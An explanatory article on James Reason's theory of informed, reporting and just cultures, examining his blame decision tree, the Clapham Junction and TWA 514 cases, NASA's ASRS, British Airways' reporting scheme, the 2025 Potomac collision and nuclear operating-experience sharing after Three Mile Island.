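# Reporting culture: James Reason's idea of a safe organization and its lessons for AI labs

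## What Reason meant by an informed, reporting and just culture

In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). The British psychologist James Reason (1938–2025) set out the idea in the 1990s as part of a theory of how organizations that run dangerous technology stay safe. Airlines and nuclear plants run reporting schemes along similar lines, and in 2026 people proposed such schemes for companies that develop AI.

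Reason studied absent-mindedness before he studied disasters. In *James Tootle Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy, Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026) recall that he had staff and students at the University of Manchester keep diaries of actions that did not go as planned. A book he wrote with Klara Mycielska in 1982 dealt mostly with harmless slips, such as spooning cat food into a teapot, but its last chapter covered catastrophes, including the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife that killed 583 people. The errors that preceded the collision were much like the everyday slips. The book did not examine the organizations in which people made such errors, and the sociologist Barry Turner and his colleagues pressed Reason on this after a seminar in Exeter in 1987. He responded ten years later with *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*.

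### Why safe organizations run short of information

An organizational accident is a rare, severe failure of a complex system that has causes at many levels of the organization. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) contrasts it with the individual accident, in which the person who errs is often the one who gets hurt. A nuclear plant or an airliner has many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures and trained crews. Every layer has gaps. Some come from unsafe acts, meaning errors or rule violations by people on the spot, and these tend to close quickly. Others come from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. A disaster happens only when the gaps in all the layers line up, which is why Reason drew the layers as slices of Swiss cheese.

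The same layers of defence that make accidents rare also leave managers with little evidence of how safe the system is. By Reason's figures, commercial aviation had stayed at about one fatal accident per million departures for 25 years, so a good or bad year was more likely to be noise than a sign of how safe flying was. A plant with no accidents may be safe or just lucky, and managers can't tell which from its record. People who see nothing go wrong also stop being afraid. Reason's extreme example is Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities withheld information about nuclear mishaps even from people in the industry who needed it, and according to the engineer Grigori Medvedev, nobody learned from those mishaps for 35 years.

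Reason's remedy is to gather the information without waiting for accidents. Some of it comes from near misses and minor incidents, which he calls "free lessons", and the rest comes from regular checks on the system's condition.

### Four parts that depend on one another

An organization that does this well has what Reason (1997, ch. 9, "Engineering a Safety Culture") calls an informed culture. The people who manage and operate the system have current knowledge of the human, technical, organizational and environmental factors that determine its safety. For his purposes, this is equivalent to a safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already defined that term by the priority an organization gives to safety, but Reason thought its definition described an ideal but not how to achieve it.

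His approach starts with the workforce, because people in direct contact with the hazards know much of what managers need to know. But they have good reasons to keep quiet. Reporting is extra work, and they may doubt that anyone will act on what they write, or want to forget what happened. Above all, they fear reprisals against themselves or their colleagues. Reason took five conditions for overcoming this reluctance from two aviation reporting schemes. Protection from discipline, confidentiality, and a separation between those who collect reports and those who punish are meant to create trust. The other two are quick feedback and an easy form.

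Trust depends on how the organization handles blame, so a reporting culture needs a just culture, in which people are encouraged to give safety information and know where acceptable behaviour ends. Reports are also worthless unless somebody uses them, so the organization needs a learning culture, which means being willing and able to draw the right conclusions from safety information and act on them. Reason thought this was the easiest part to set up and the hardest to make work. His example is Barings Bank, whose London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore dealings were unaccounted for but, shortly before the bank collapsed, were still putting other matters first. Such inaction also damages reporting, because few things discourage people more than the sense that nothing comes of their reports.

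In the fourth part, the flexible culture, authority shifts when the organization is under strain. On the US Navy aircraft carriers that Reason cites, it passes from the highest-ranking people to those with the most relevant expertise when most of the planes are flying off on missions, and returns to the usual ranks when the rush is over. This works only where senior people respect the skills of front-line staff and have invested in training them.

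Reason opens the chapter by noting that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied 42-fold between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes the "lion's share" of this difference to safety culture. But he measured no airline's culture, and he grants that national and company resources matter too, so the cause of the difference remains open.

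Reason is more cautious about reporting itself. In a Swedish study he cites, a reporting scheme led workers to suggest more improvements, but accidents did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, workers also learned how to recognize a critical incident. The severity of injuries then fell by 56 per cent, but accidents were as frequent as before. This research dealt mainly with injuries to individual workers, so it is a poor test of a theory about organizational accidents. A better test is hard to find because, as Reason points out, organizational accidents are too rare to count.

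### Why neither punishment nor amnesty will do

Reason rejects two simple rules about blame. The first is to punish every serious error. He quotes an English judge, Lord Denning, who held in 1978 that in some activities a single lapse from a high professional standard is enough to justify dismissal. Reason replies that everyone errs sooner or later, so an airline that followed this rule would eventually sack all its pilots. The rule also ignores the working conditions that provoke errors, and the purpose of collecting reports is to fix those conditions.

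Reason calls a "no blame" rule neither feasible nor desirable. A few unsafe acts are outrageous, such as sabotage, drunkenness at the controls and reckless disregard of procedures. Workers generally know who the habitual offenders are, and are the people most likely to be hurt by them. If they see these colleagues go unpunished day after day, they stop believing the system is fair. This part of the theory is easy to misread. Hudson's 1999 conference paper *Safety Culture* lists Reason's components and describes the just culture as one of "no blame", in the same sentence that gives it a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

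### The decision tree

Reason offers a decision tree for drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Investigators should apply it separately to each unsafe act in an accident or serious near miss.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the action? | Ask about the consequences | Ask about substances |
| Did the person intend the consequences? | Sabotage, malevolent damage, suicide | Ask about substances |
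| Was an unauthorized substance involved? | Substance abuse, mitigated if the person took it for a medical condition | Ask about violations |
| Was the person knowingly violating safe operating procedures? | Possible reckless violation if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a violation induced by the system | Apply the substitution test |
| Would a comparable person probably have done the same? | Blameless error, with training or counselling if the person has a history of unsafe acts | Ask about training |
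| Were there deficiencies in training, selection or experience? | Error induced by the system, largely blameless | Possible negligent error |

The two questions on intention identify crimes. If someone meant to cause a disaster, the organization will usually have to hand the case to the courts. As an example of substance use, Reason describes a co-pilot who misheard an altitude on the approach to Nairobi and set the autopilot for a height about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain pulled up just in time. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm, without authorization, with drugs that cause drowsiness. Reason thinks this was clearly wrong, but less wrong than drinking on duty.

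A worker who breaks a rule is not always at fault. The 1998 paper illustrates this with three cases from David Marx, an aircraft engineer with legal training. In each case, a technician inspects a fuselage at night and misses a crack. The first uses a work stand and bright lights. The second walks underneath with a flashlight to save effort. The third finds the stand broken and no lights available, on a short-handed shift with the aircraft about to leave, and decides that a flashlight inspection is better than none. The second and third technicians broke the same rule, yet Reason holds the company responsible for what the third one did. This is why, right after asking whether a worker broke a rule, Reason asks whether the procedures were good and whether anyone could have followed them.

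Marx later went further and argued that investigators should look for reckless risk-taking whether or not a rule existed. Someone who tows an aircraft through a crowded gate area with nobody watching the wing tips may be reckless even if no rule requires watchers. Reason reports this argument and calls decisions about recklessness very fine judgements. If Marx is right, the tree puts too much emphasis on rule-breaking.

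Next comes the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, a training captain at Aer Lingus. Investigators imagine someone in the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, facing the same situation as it looked at the time. If that person would probably have done the same, blame only hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar. If the substitute would have acted differently, investigators next examine whether the organization trained and selected the person properly. Previous history comes last and does not change the judgment of the act itself, though a very absent-minded controller who is blameless this time may still be better off in another job.

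Reason treats malevolent damage and unmitigated substance abuse as unacceptable. Mitigated substance abuse, possible recklessness and possible negligence fall in a grey area that calls for careful judgement. He treats the rest as blameless unless there are aggravating factors. He writes that "experience suggests" perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless in this sense. He cites no count of cases to support this estimate, and any count would depend on how people judged the answers to the tree's questions.

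### The technician at Clapham Junction

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction in London, then hit a third. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. A signal had failed to turn red, and the public inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), traced the failure to one old wire.

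Two weeks before the accident, on a Sunday, a senior technician with sixteen years at British Rail had rewired the signal's controls. He should have disconnected the old wire at both ends, but he left one end attached to a fuse. He pushed the other end aside without cutting it back, tying it away or taping the bare tip. His supervisor was outside working with a track gang and never entered the room. Nobody did the independent wire count that would have exposed the mistake. The day before the accident, work on the neighbouring relay nudged the wire back onto its old terminal, and current reached the signal when it should not have.

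Reason uses the case to illustrate an error induced by the system. The technician passes the early questions because he meant no harm and did not knowingly break a rule; he told the inquiry he believed that a wire pushed aside was safe. In Reason's view he fails the substitution test, because he was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without proper training or supervision. But the next question takes his training into account, and because British Rail was at fault for that, his error counts as largely blameless.

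Hidden's inquiry, however, found that the technician's habits, leaving old wires at full length and not tying them back, were "almost a school of thought" among technicians and even supervisors in the department. One of those colleagues would probably have done the same in his place. The technician therefore passes Reason's test as worded, since it asks about a substitute with comparable qualifications and experience. He would fail only if the substitute were a properly trained technician.

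Two further errors had nothing to do with habit. The technician left the wire on the fuse and left its tip untaped. Hidden found both errors totally uncharacteristic of him, and the technician himself said he could not understand how the first had happened. Bad training does not explain these errors well. They look more like the slips Reason had collected in his diaries, which any careful person might make. The tree is supposed to be applied to each unsafe act separately, so it should be used at least twice here, and it would probably lead to "blameless" by two different routes.

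The verdict is therefore better supported than the reasoning that led to it. British Rail's counsel told the inquiry that British Rail was to blame for the bad practices. Hidden still wrote that the technician carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", but that he shared it with many others and did himself an injustice by accepting nearly all of it. Reason's categories don't include a person who is responsible but should not be punished. The railway also needed to work at retaining what it had learned. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) noted similarities to Clapham and worried that the industry was forgetting its lessons.

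### Can managers build a culture?

Reason's chapter has "engineering" in its title, and many social scientists object to the word. They see culture as something an organization is, which grows out of the beliefs and values of all its members and can't be installed by a manager. In *Perspectives on safety culture*, Glendon and Stanton call this view interpretive and contrast it with the "functionalist" view, which treats culture as a management tool. If everyone in an organization creates its culture, and different groups have their own cultures, then managers who try to change it quickly from above are working from a wrong model and will probably fail.

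Reason sides with the managers. He relies on the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who held that adults' collective values are extremely hard to change on purpose, while practices depend on structures and systems and are easier to change. An organization can, for example, set up a reporting office, rewrite its disciplinary procedure and send a monthly bulletin. Reason expects belief to come later, since "using and doing" lead to "thinking and believing".

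By the end of the chapter, Reason concedes that having the parts of a safety culture is not enough. He imagines a technical manager who ticks off the parts (a reporting scheme, a fair disciplinary method, some latitude for supervisors, some reforms) and asks whether they make a safety culture. Reason responds by asking who on the board is responsible for organizational safety, how large the safety department's budget is, and whether a job there is a good career move or a dead end. He acknowledges the force of the view that a culture is something an organization is, and maintains only that the organization must first have the parts. He leaves the rest to "organizational chemistry".

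This is a sensible retreat, and Hudson draws the line in much the same place when he describes companies with impressive safety procedures that their members do not yet believe in. But the retreat makes the theory less useful as a guide to action, because the parts are necessary by Reason's account and nobody can say when they will be enough. Measurement had not settled the question when Glendon and Stanton wrote. Researchers had struggled to find a link between what employees say about safety in questionnaires and how safely they behave, though Glendon and Stanton allow that poor methods may be the reason.

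### Who draws the line?

In *Just culture*, Sidney Dekker (2008), then at Lund University's school of aviation, criticizes the idea of a just culture itself. He argues that people make an act blameworthy afterwards, when they choose one description of the event over others, and that blameworthiness is not a property of the act that investigators can discover. He gives the example of a surgeon in New Zealand charged with manslaughter after three patients died. One can describe the deaths as a crime, as a failure to check the skills of doctors arriving from abroad, or as the fault of a hospital that gave him medical students for assistants. Each description leads to a different remedy.

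Dekker then takes up three questions from Reason's tree. To determine whether the person intended the result, he argues, somebody has to decide what intent is and how to prove it. The second question is whether the person knowingly violated procedures. Skilled workers adapt written rules all the time because the rules never quite fit the job, and calling this a violation assumes that the rule was right. The third is whether the training was deficient, and training that seems deficient from one angle may be above the industry standard from another. The Clapham case supports him on this point, since the result of the substitution test there depends on whom the judge imagines as the substitute.

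Dekker therefore thinks what matters is who draws the line. As evidence that people who might report care about this too, he cites a 50 per cent drop in incident reports after prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. A 2003 European directive barred states from prosecuting people for incidents they had reported, except in cases of gross negligence, but left each state's courts to define gross negligence.

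Reason can partly answer this, mostly from the 1997 chapter. He twice calls for a "jury" of the person's peers, and his questions to the imaginary manager include who decides on discipline, whether peers and union representatives take part, and whether there is an appeal. Dekker likewise wants the expertise of fellow practitioners in the decision. He objects only to guidance that treats a clearly drawn line as sufficient, not to judgement itself. Reason is open to that criticism because he writes of an agreed set of principles for drawing the line.

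A recent experiment suggests that the line is hard to draw. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short videos of unsafe acts in healthcare to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, patient representatives and journalists. Participants sorted each act into honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4 per cent of the time overall and 67.4 per cent of the time for reckless acts, where guessing would give about a third. The study did not test Reason's tree, and its reference answers were the researchers' consensus, not an outside standard. Still, participants agreed with the researchers most often on the acts Reason most wants punished, and much less often on those in the middle, where his tree is supposed to help.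 Real cases may well be harder, because the videos deliberately contained no deaths, and hindsight tends to make people judge an act more harshly when its outcome is worse.

Reason and Dekker disagree substantially about penalties. Reason would dismiss the few who are reckless, partly to protect their colleagues. Dekker advises organizations to abolish suspensions and financial penalties after incidents. He argues that people who do not fear blame will give a fuller account of what they did and help put it right, which he considers a better form of accountability than punishment. They largely agree about ordinary errors, since Reason would not punish those either. Reason's approach is better for habitual offenders whom everyone on the shift can name, because Dekker's paper offers their colleagues little protection. Dekker does acknowledge a drawback of his own programme that Reason's chapter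 does not discuss. Stronger protection for reports makes it harder for patients or bereaved families, who may not want revenge, to find out what happened.

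## Aviation: confidential reports to NASA and within British Airways

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the national scheme that lets American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report errors and hazards in confidence. NASA has run it since April 1976. Reason drew his conditions for a reporting culture from ASRS and an internal scheme at British Airways.

### The crash of TWA flight 514

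On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 nautical miles out. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, a minimum altitude that applied only closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountainside in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

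NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. The official accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia*, adopted in November 1975, largely supports this account. It describes an October flight by an unnamed airline whose crew worked out after landing that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the radio beacon they were flying towards. TWA 514 crashed about 25 nautical miles from the airport. The NTSB calls the earlier mistake "near-fatal" but does not say how close the plane came to the ground. At 1,800 feet, the earlier plane would have passed about 130 feet above the spot where TWA 514 hit. A later NASA paper,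 *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, identifies the airline as United.

The October crew had reported their mistake to a company programme, then less than a year old, that let pilots file without giving their names and promised not to punish them. The NTSB found that the airline had contacted the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport. The airline then went over the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It sent a warning to its own crews, but TWA's pilots never saw it. NASA's newsletter says that the airline shared the information only with its own pilots, which is nearly right but leaves out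 the contact with the tower.

TWA and the US Air Force had also warned the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. The NTSB found that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years, and listed its failure to clear it up among the factors that contributed to the crash. A national reporting scheme might have saved flight 514 by alerting its crew, but it's less clear that one more report would have made the FAA act.

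Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA set up its own reporting programme in May 1975. But it also wrote the rules, fined people and suspended their licences, and according to NASA, it soon came to expect that these roles would discourage reporting. So it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted the data for their work on human error. The FAA still pays for most of the system.

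### What happens to a report

In 2023, ASRS alerted the FAA that a published chart and the chart controllers used showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and promised a correction by October. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives this as an example of a successful alert and describes the steps every report goes through.

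Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each new report within five working days. They set aside accidents and crimes, which the scheme doesn't cover, and combine reports of the same event. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, leaving out anything that could identify the reporter. ASRS sends urgent matters as an alert bulletin and the rest as a "For Your Information" notice, but it can't order anyone to act on them.

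Analysts then choose some reports for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clear up details, which is one reason the scheme does not rely on anonymous reports. *Engineering a Safety Culture* adds that managers more easily dismiss an anonymous report as the work of a troublemaker, and that people in a small company can often guess who wrote it. ASRS instead de-identifies reports, which means that analysts remove whatever could reveal who filed them. At a national level this includes the names, date, time, flight number and airline. The top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date of receipt, goes back to the reporter. After a final check, the coded report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

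The returned strip matters because it is the reporter's proof of having filed, which may be needed to escape a penalty. Under the current rule, FAA Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA may still find that a reporter broke a regulation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence.
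- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days.

When Reason wrote, the rule was much the same, except that the ten days ran from the violation. They can now run from the day the person became aware of the violation, or should have. The rule is mostly easier to apply than Reason's substitution test, because the FAA can settle two of the conditions from dates and records. It is also narrower, because it doesn't protect a pilot whose honest mistake causes an accident, although Reason would often call that pilot blameless.

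ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first, some 30,000 in 1995 and 106,087 in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed with the US budget office, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 for 2025. Airlines would forward 107,100 of these from their own reporting programmes, so the growth since the 1990s doesn't necessarily mean that pilots have become more candid. Some of it probably reflects easier electronic forwarding. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year.

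Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026, ASRS took in 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The best figures on what happens to alerts are old. Billings, one of the system's founders, counted 130 alert bulletins in its first three months. The FAA and others answered 108, and action was under way on 70. By 1994, according to Reason's chapter, the response rate for bulletins and notices together was 65 per cent, and a response may be just a letter.

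### Named reports and flight recorders at British Airways

According to Reason's chapter, the British Airways Safety Information System (BASIS) began in 1990 and had three main sources of information. The first was the Air Safety Report, which flight crew had to file under their own names after any safety-related event. In return, the airline promised not to discipline people for what they reported, except in rare cases where someone had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken. This exception is close to the substitution test, and the company judges when it applies.

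Named reports were good on technical and procedural matters but weaker on why people had erred. So from 1992, the airline invited each pilot who filed one to fill in a confidential questionnaire as well. Only the safety department saw the answers, and its head promised to destroy each form after processing. The department received 550 usable replies in the first year. But the form asked pilots whether they had made a "slip" or a "mistake", in the psychologists' sense, and many did not understand the difference. Some also complained that the questions were too negative. In 1995, the department replaced the form with open questions in plain language and had about a dozen volunteer flight crew classify the answers. This was more work for the airline, but the classifications became much more reliable.

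The third source was software that scanned the data recorder from every flight for anything outside safe norms, such as an unusual approach, so it did not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Technical managers and representatives of the pilots' union discussed the more serious events at a monthly meeting. If an event was serious enough, the union representative had to talk to the crew about it, but did not tell managers who they were. The airline could thus learn about errors that pilots had not noticed or preferred not to mention, and still ask them for an explanation.

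The two schemes meet Reason's five conditions in different ways:

| Condition | ASRS | British Airways in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from discipline | The FAA waives fines and suspensions for inadvertent violations | The airline disciplines only unreasonable risk-taking |
| Confidentiality | Analysts remove identities and destroy the original | Reports carry names, but questionnaires and recorder data are confidential |
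| Separation from those who punish | NASA collects reports, and the FAA enforces the rules | Only the safety department sees questionnaires, and the union shields crews |
| Feedback | Alerts, a public database and a monthly newsletter | A monthly bulletin with the progress of action on incidents |
| Ease of filing | A form that takes about half an hour, online or on paper | Open questions without jargon |

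An airline can investigate a named report in detail and change its own training the next month, which NASA can't do, but its staff have to trust their employer. NASA warns that companies may be tempted to withhold information that makes them look bad, and that information kept inside one company doesn't reach the rest of the industry, as happened before TWA 514 crashed. American airlines now get some of the advantages of both systems by running their own programmes and forwarding reports to ASRS.

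Reason derived his five conditions from two schemes he considered successful. He did not compare these schemes with ones that failed, so his evidence cannot show which conditions are essential. The case for protecting people who report is the strongest, since in Dekker's example, reports halved after prosecutors took controllers to court. In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting people who report air traffic incidents.

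### Does reporting prevent accidents?

Reason gives two figures in favour of the British Airways scheme. The number of Air Safety Reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and the number that the airline rated as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Together these figures are encouraging, because an increase in trivial reports alone would have lowered the share of serious reports but not their number.

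The figures still don't show that reporting made the airline safer. The airline's own staff rated the risk of each event by judging how severe it was and how likely it was to happen again. If they grew more confident that they had fixed a problem, or just more used to seeing it, the ratings could fall even if flying was no safer. The comparison covers only two half-years, so an unusually bad start to 1993 would exaggerate the improvement. Reason offers no figures from an airline without such a scheme, and British Airways may have changed its training, aircraft or procedures in the meantime. The figures also come from an article co-written by Mike O'Leary, a British Airways captain who helped run the programme.

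The two Swedish workplace studies that Reason cites at least looked at injuries rather than reports, but neither found a significant fall in the number of accidents. Reason concludes that people need to be told clearly what counts as an incident. That is reasonable advice for running a scheme, but it doesn't explain this result. He took the results from a review of accident prevention programmes rather than the studies themselves.

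ASRS has far more data, but NASA still acknowledges that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable". The reports also can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common, because people choose what to report and NASA doesn't check whether their accounts are true. Instead, NASA points to changes that the reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight. These are real results, though one can't tell how many of them would have happened without the reports.

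Broader research on safety culture is somewhat more favourable. In *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, a literature review for the FAA, Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that a positive safety culture goes together with lower accident rates and a greater willingness to report, across industries and countries. They think it is reasonable to hypothesize that improving the culture would improve these outcomes. The link could also run the other way, since people who see few accidents may rate their employer's safety culture more highly.

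The safest conclusion from the record is only that these schemes reveal hazards that nobody would otherwise have written down, and that some of those hazards get fixed.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The final investigation report named a wide range of causes, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026), but a shortage of data was not one of them.

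Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented findings from the NTSB's safety data group, which examined six reporting systems, including ASRS. People had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described several problems that investigators later found in the accident, including crowded airspace, poor radio communication, controllers doing two jobs at once and helicopters flying too high.

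Radar and other tracking data showed much more. Aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. They came within 1,000 feet about 66 times a month, and within 500 feet between five and six times. On Route 4, the helicopter route involved in the accident, 49 per cent of helicopters flew above the altitude limit at least once. Flying magazine called more than 15,000 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 "near misses". That is too strong for most of them, but in 85 cases, according to FlightGlobal, the aircraft were less than 457 metres apart horizontally and 61 metres vertically.

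Hardly anyone had used these records. Price found that the organizations involved had limited awareness of the data, that some of the systems had never been used to track close encounters, and that the term had no standard definition. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* reports that an important FAA risk tool failed to detect the danger, identifying no near-midair collision among more than 800 incidents in the area over three years.

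The Army's safety system had no record of near misses around the airport. Its aircrews seldom took part in voluntary reporting, and it had no programme for checking helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high. British Airways had been scanning its aircraft's flight recorders for that kind of deviation some thirty years earlier. The NTSB also found that staff at the FAA's air traffic organization feared retaliation for raising safety issues, so there may have been more close calls that nobody reported.

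Some people recognized the danger before the collision. The important warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight, and staff at an airport with hundreds of loosely defined encounters a month may well have come to see those encounters as normal. But *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* notes that local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known conflict areas and that the FAA did not act on their recommendations. The NTSB included that failure to act in the probable cause, along with the FAA's placing of the route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review routes and available data regularly. A helicopter working group had also proposed safety changes to Route 4, but the FAA did not adopt them. It closed parts of the route after the collision.

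## Nuclear power: INSAG-15 and the sharing of operating experience

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the crew of another American nuclear plant met the same fault and misread it the same way. Engineers wrote the lesson down within weeks, but it never reached the operators who needed it. Nuclear plants now run formal programmes for sharing operating experience, which is the record of events and near misses and the lessons people draw from it.

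### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later described the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. The valve stuck open instead of closing when the pressure fell, and the reactor kept losing water.

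The operators had no direct gauge of how much water was in the reactor. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. With the valve on top of the tank open, that level rose even as the reactor lost water, so the operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the event did no serious harm.

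The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, traced what became of the lesson. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, proposed telling operators when they could safely turn the pumps off. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn wrote that at full power the same event would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to send clear instructions. The department that dealt with customers worried that the pumps might then fill the cooling system completely, and in August it asked another department to settle whether this would happen. Nobody had done so by the following March. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately analysed how the pressurizer could mislead operators. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission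 (NRC) had also warned of the danger, but the NRC did not alert the plants either.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running near full power. The crew cut back the pumps, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. Part of the core melted, though nobody was injured. In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the industry's trade association, NEI, blames equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition. The Davis-Besse crew had also misunderstood their reactor's condition, which makes this an unusually clear real-world case for Reason's substitution test.

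Two newspaper articles soon suggested that prompt sharing of the manufacturer's analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious. NRC staff considered this question in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (1979). The suggestion is plausible, because Dunn's instructions addressed the error the crew later made. But a bulletin may not have been enough without retraining, since operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up. NRC investigators also examined whether Babcock & Wilcox had met its legal duty to report safety defects. In November 1979 the company widened its reporting procedures to include matters with "safety implications".

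### What the American industry built

In remarks published by the National Academies, an industry speaker said the lessons of the accident should receive "the widest possible publication". In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects event reports from American plants, picks out the important ones and sends their lessons to the other plants. Its teams also visit plants to check whether they have acted on the lessons. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and made Michelson its first director.

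These bodies gave somebody the job of passing lessons from one plant to another, a job nobody had clearly held in 1978. Serious events at American plants became much rarer over the next two decades. But the plants also improved their training, control rooms and equipment in those years, so one can't say how much of the decline came from sharing reports.

### From a definition to a method

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), brought the term "safety culture" into use after Chernobyl. *Safety Culture*, known as INSAG-4 (1991), defines it as the characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

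Reason's complaint that the definition describes an ideal but not how to reach it is only partly fair. INSAG expected readers to say they already did all this, so it listed tangible signs of a safety culture and added questions for organizations to ask themselves. But such questions are better for recognizing a safety culture than for building one. INSAG returned to the problem in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (INSAG-15, 2002).

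INSAG-15 uses a simple three-stage model of how organizations develop. In the first stage, people see safety as a technical matter of obeying outside rules. In the second, the organization sets its own safety goals and plans its work around them, but specialists still largely impose safety on the workforce. In the third, most employees help improve safety and openly challenge bad practice. INSAG says the stages overlap and warns organizations not to neglect rules and engineering as they progress. It thinks most nuclear organizations have good engineering and clear goals, but that fewer have most of their employees actively involved.

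### The reporting culture in INSAG-15

Section 3.4 of INSAG-15, on reporting, is where INSAG comes closest to Reason's ideas. It says that employees should report even minor concerns, and that the findings should go promptly to anyone in the organization or the industry who might have the same problem. INSAG considers this "horizontal" communication, which failed between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, particularly important.

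Like Reason, INSAG thinks that people must trust managers not to punish them for reporting. It makes exceptions for wilful acts and for deliberately breaking a procedure known to be "workable, intelligible and correct". Reason's decision tree has the same three adjectives in the same order, so the wording probably came from him, directly or at second hand. INSAG-15 does not cite him, but its only four references are all IAEA publications.

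INSAG-15 adopts less of Reason's reasoning. It has no substitution test, and the section's closing checklist is harsher than the text above it. The text treats it as a difficult case when a conscientious worker keeps making mistakes despite retraining. The checklist puts "significant and repeated shortcomings in competence" among culpable incidents, next to malicious acts. It also lists deliberate violations, with no exception for procedures that nobody could have followed. A manager who used only the checklist might punish the aircraft technician with the broken work stand, whom Reason excuses.

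INSAG also holds that in a good reporting culture, people find it unacceptable not to report a safety issue. A nuclear worker who keeps quiet has therefore broken a norm, whereas American pilots file with ASRS voluntarily. The norm gives workers a reason to report beyond the absence of punishment, but it is hard to enforce because managers may never hear of an unreported mistake. It also gives someone who has kept quiet for a week a new reason to stay quiet, since a report would reveal the delay. INSAG tells supervisors to ask themselves what they did when a staff member failed to report a near miss, but does not say what they should do.

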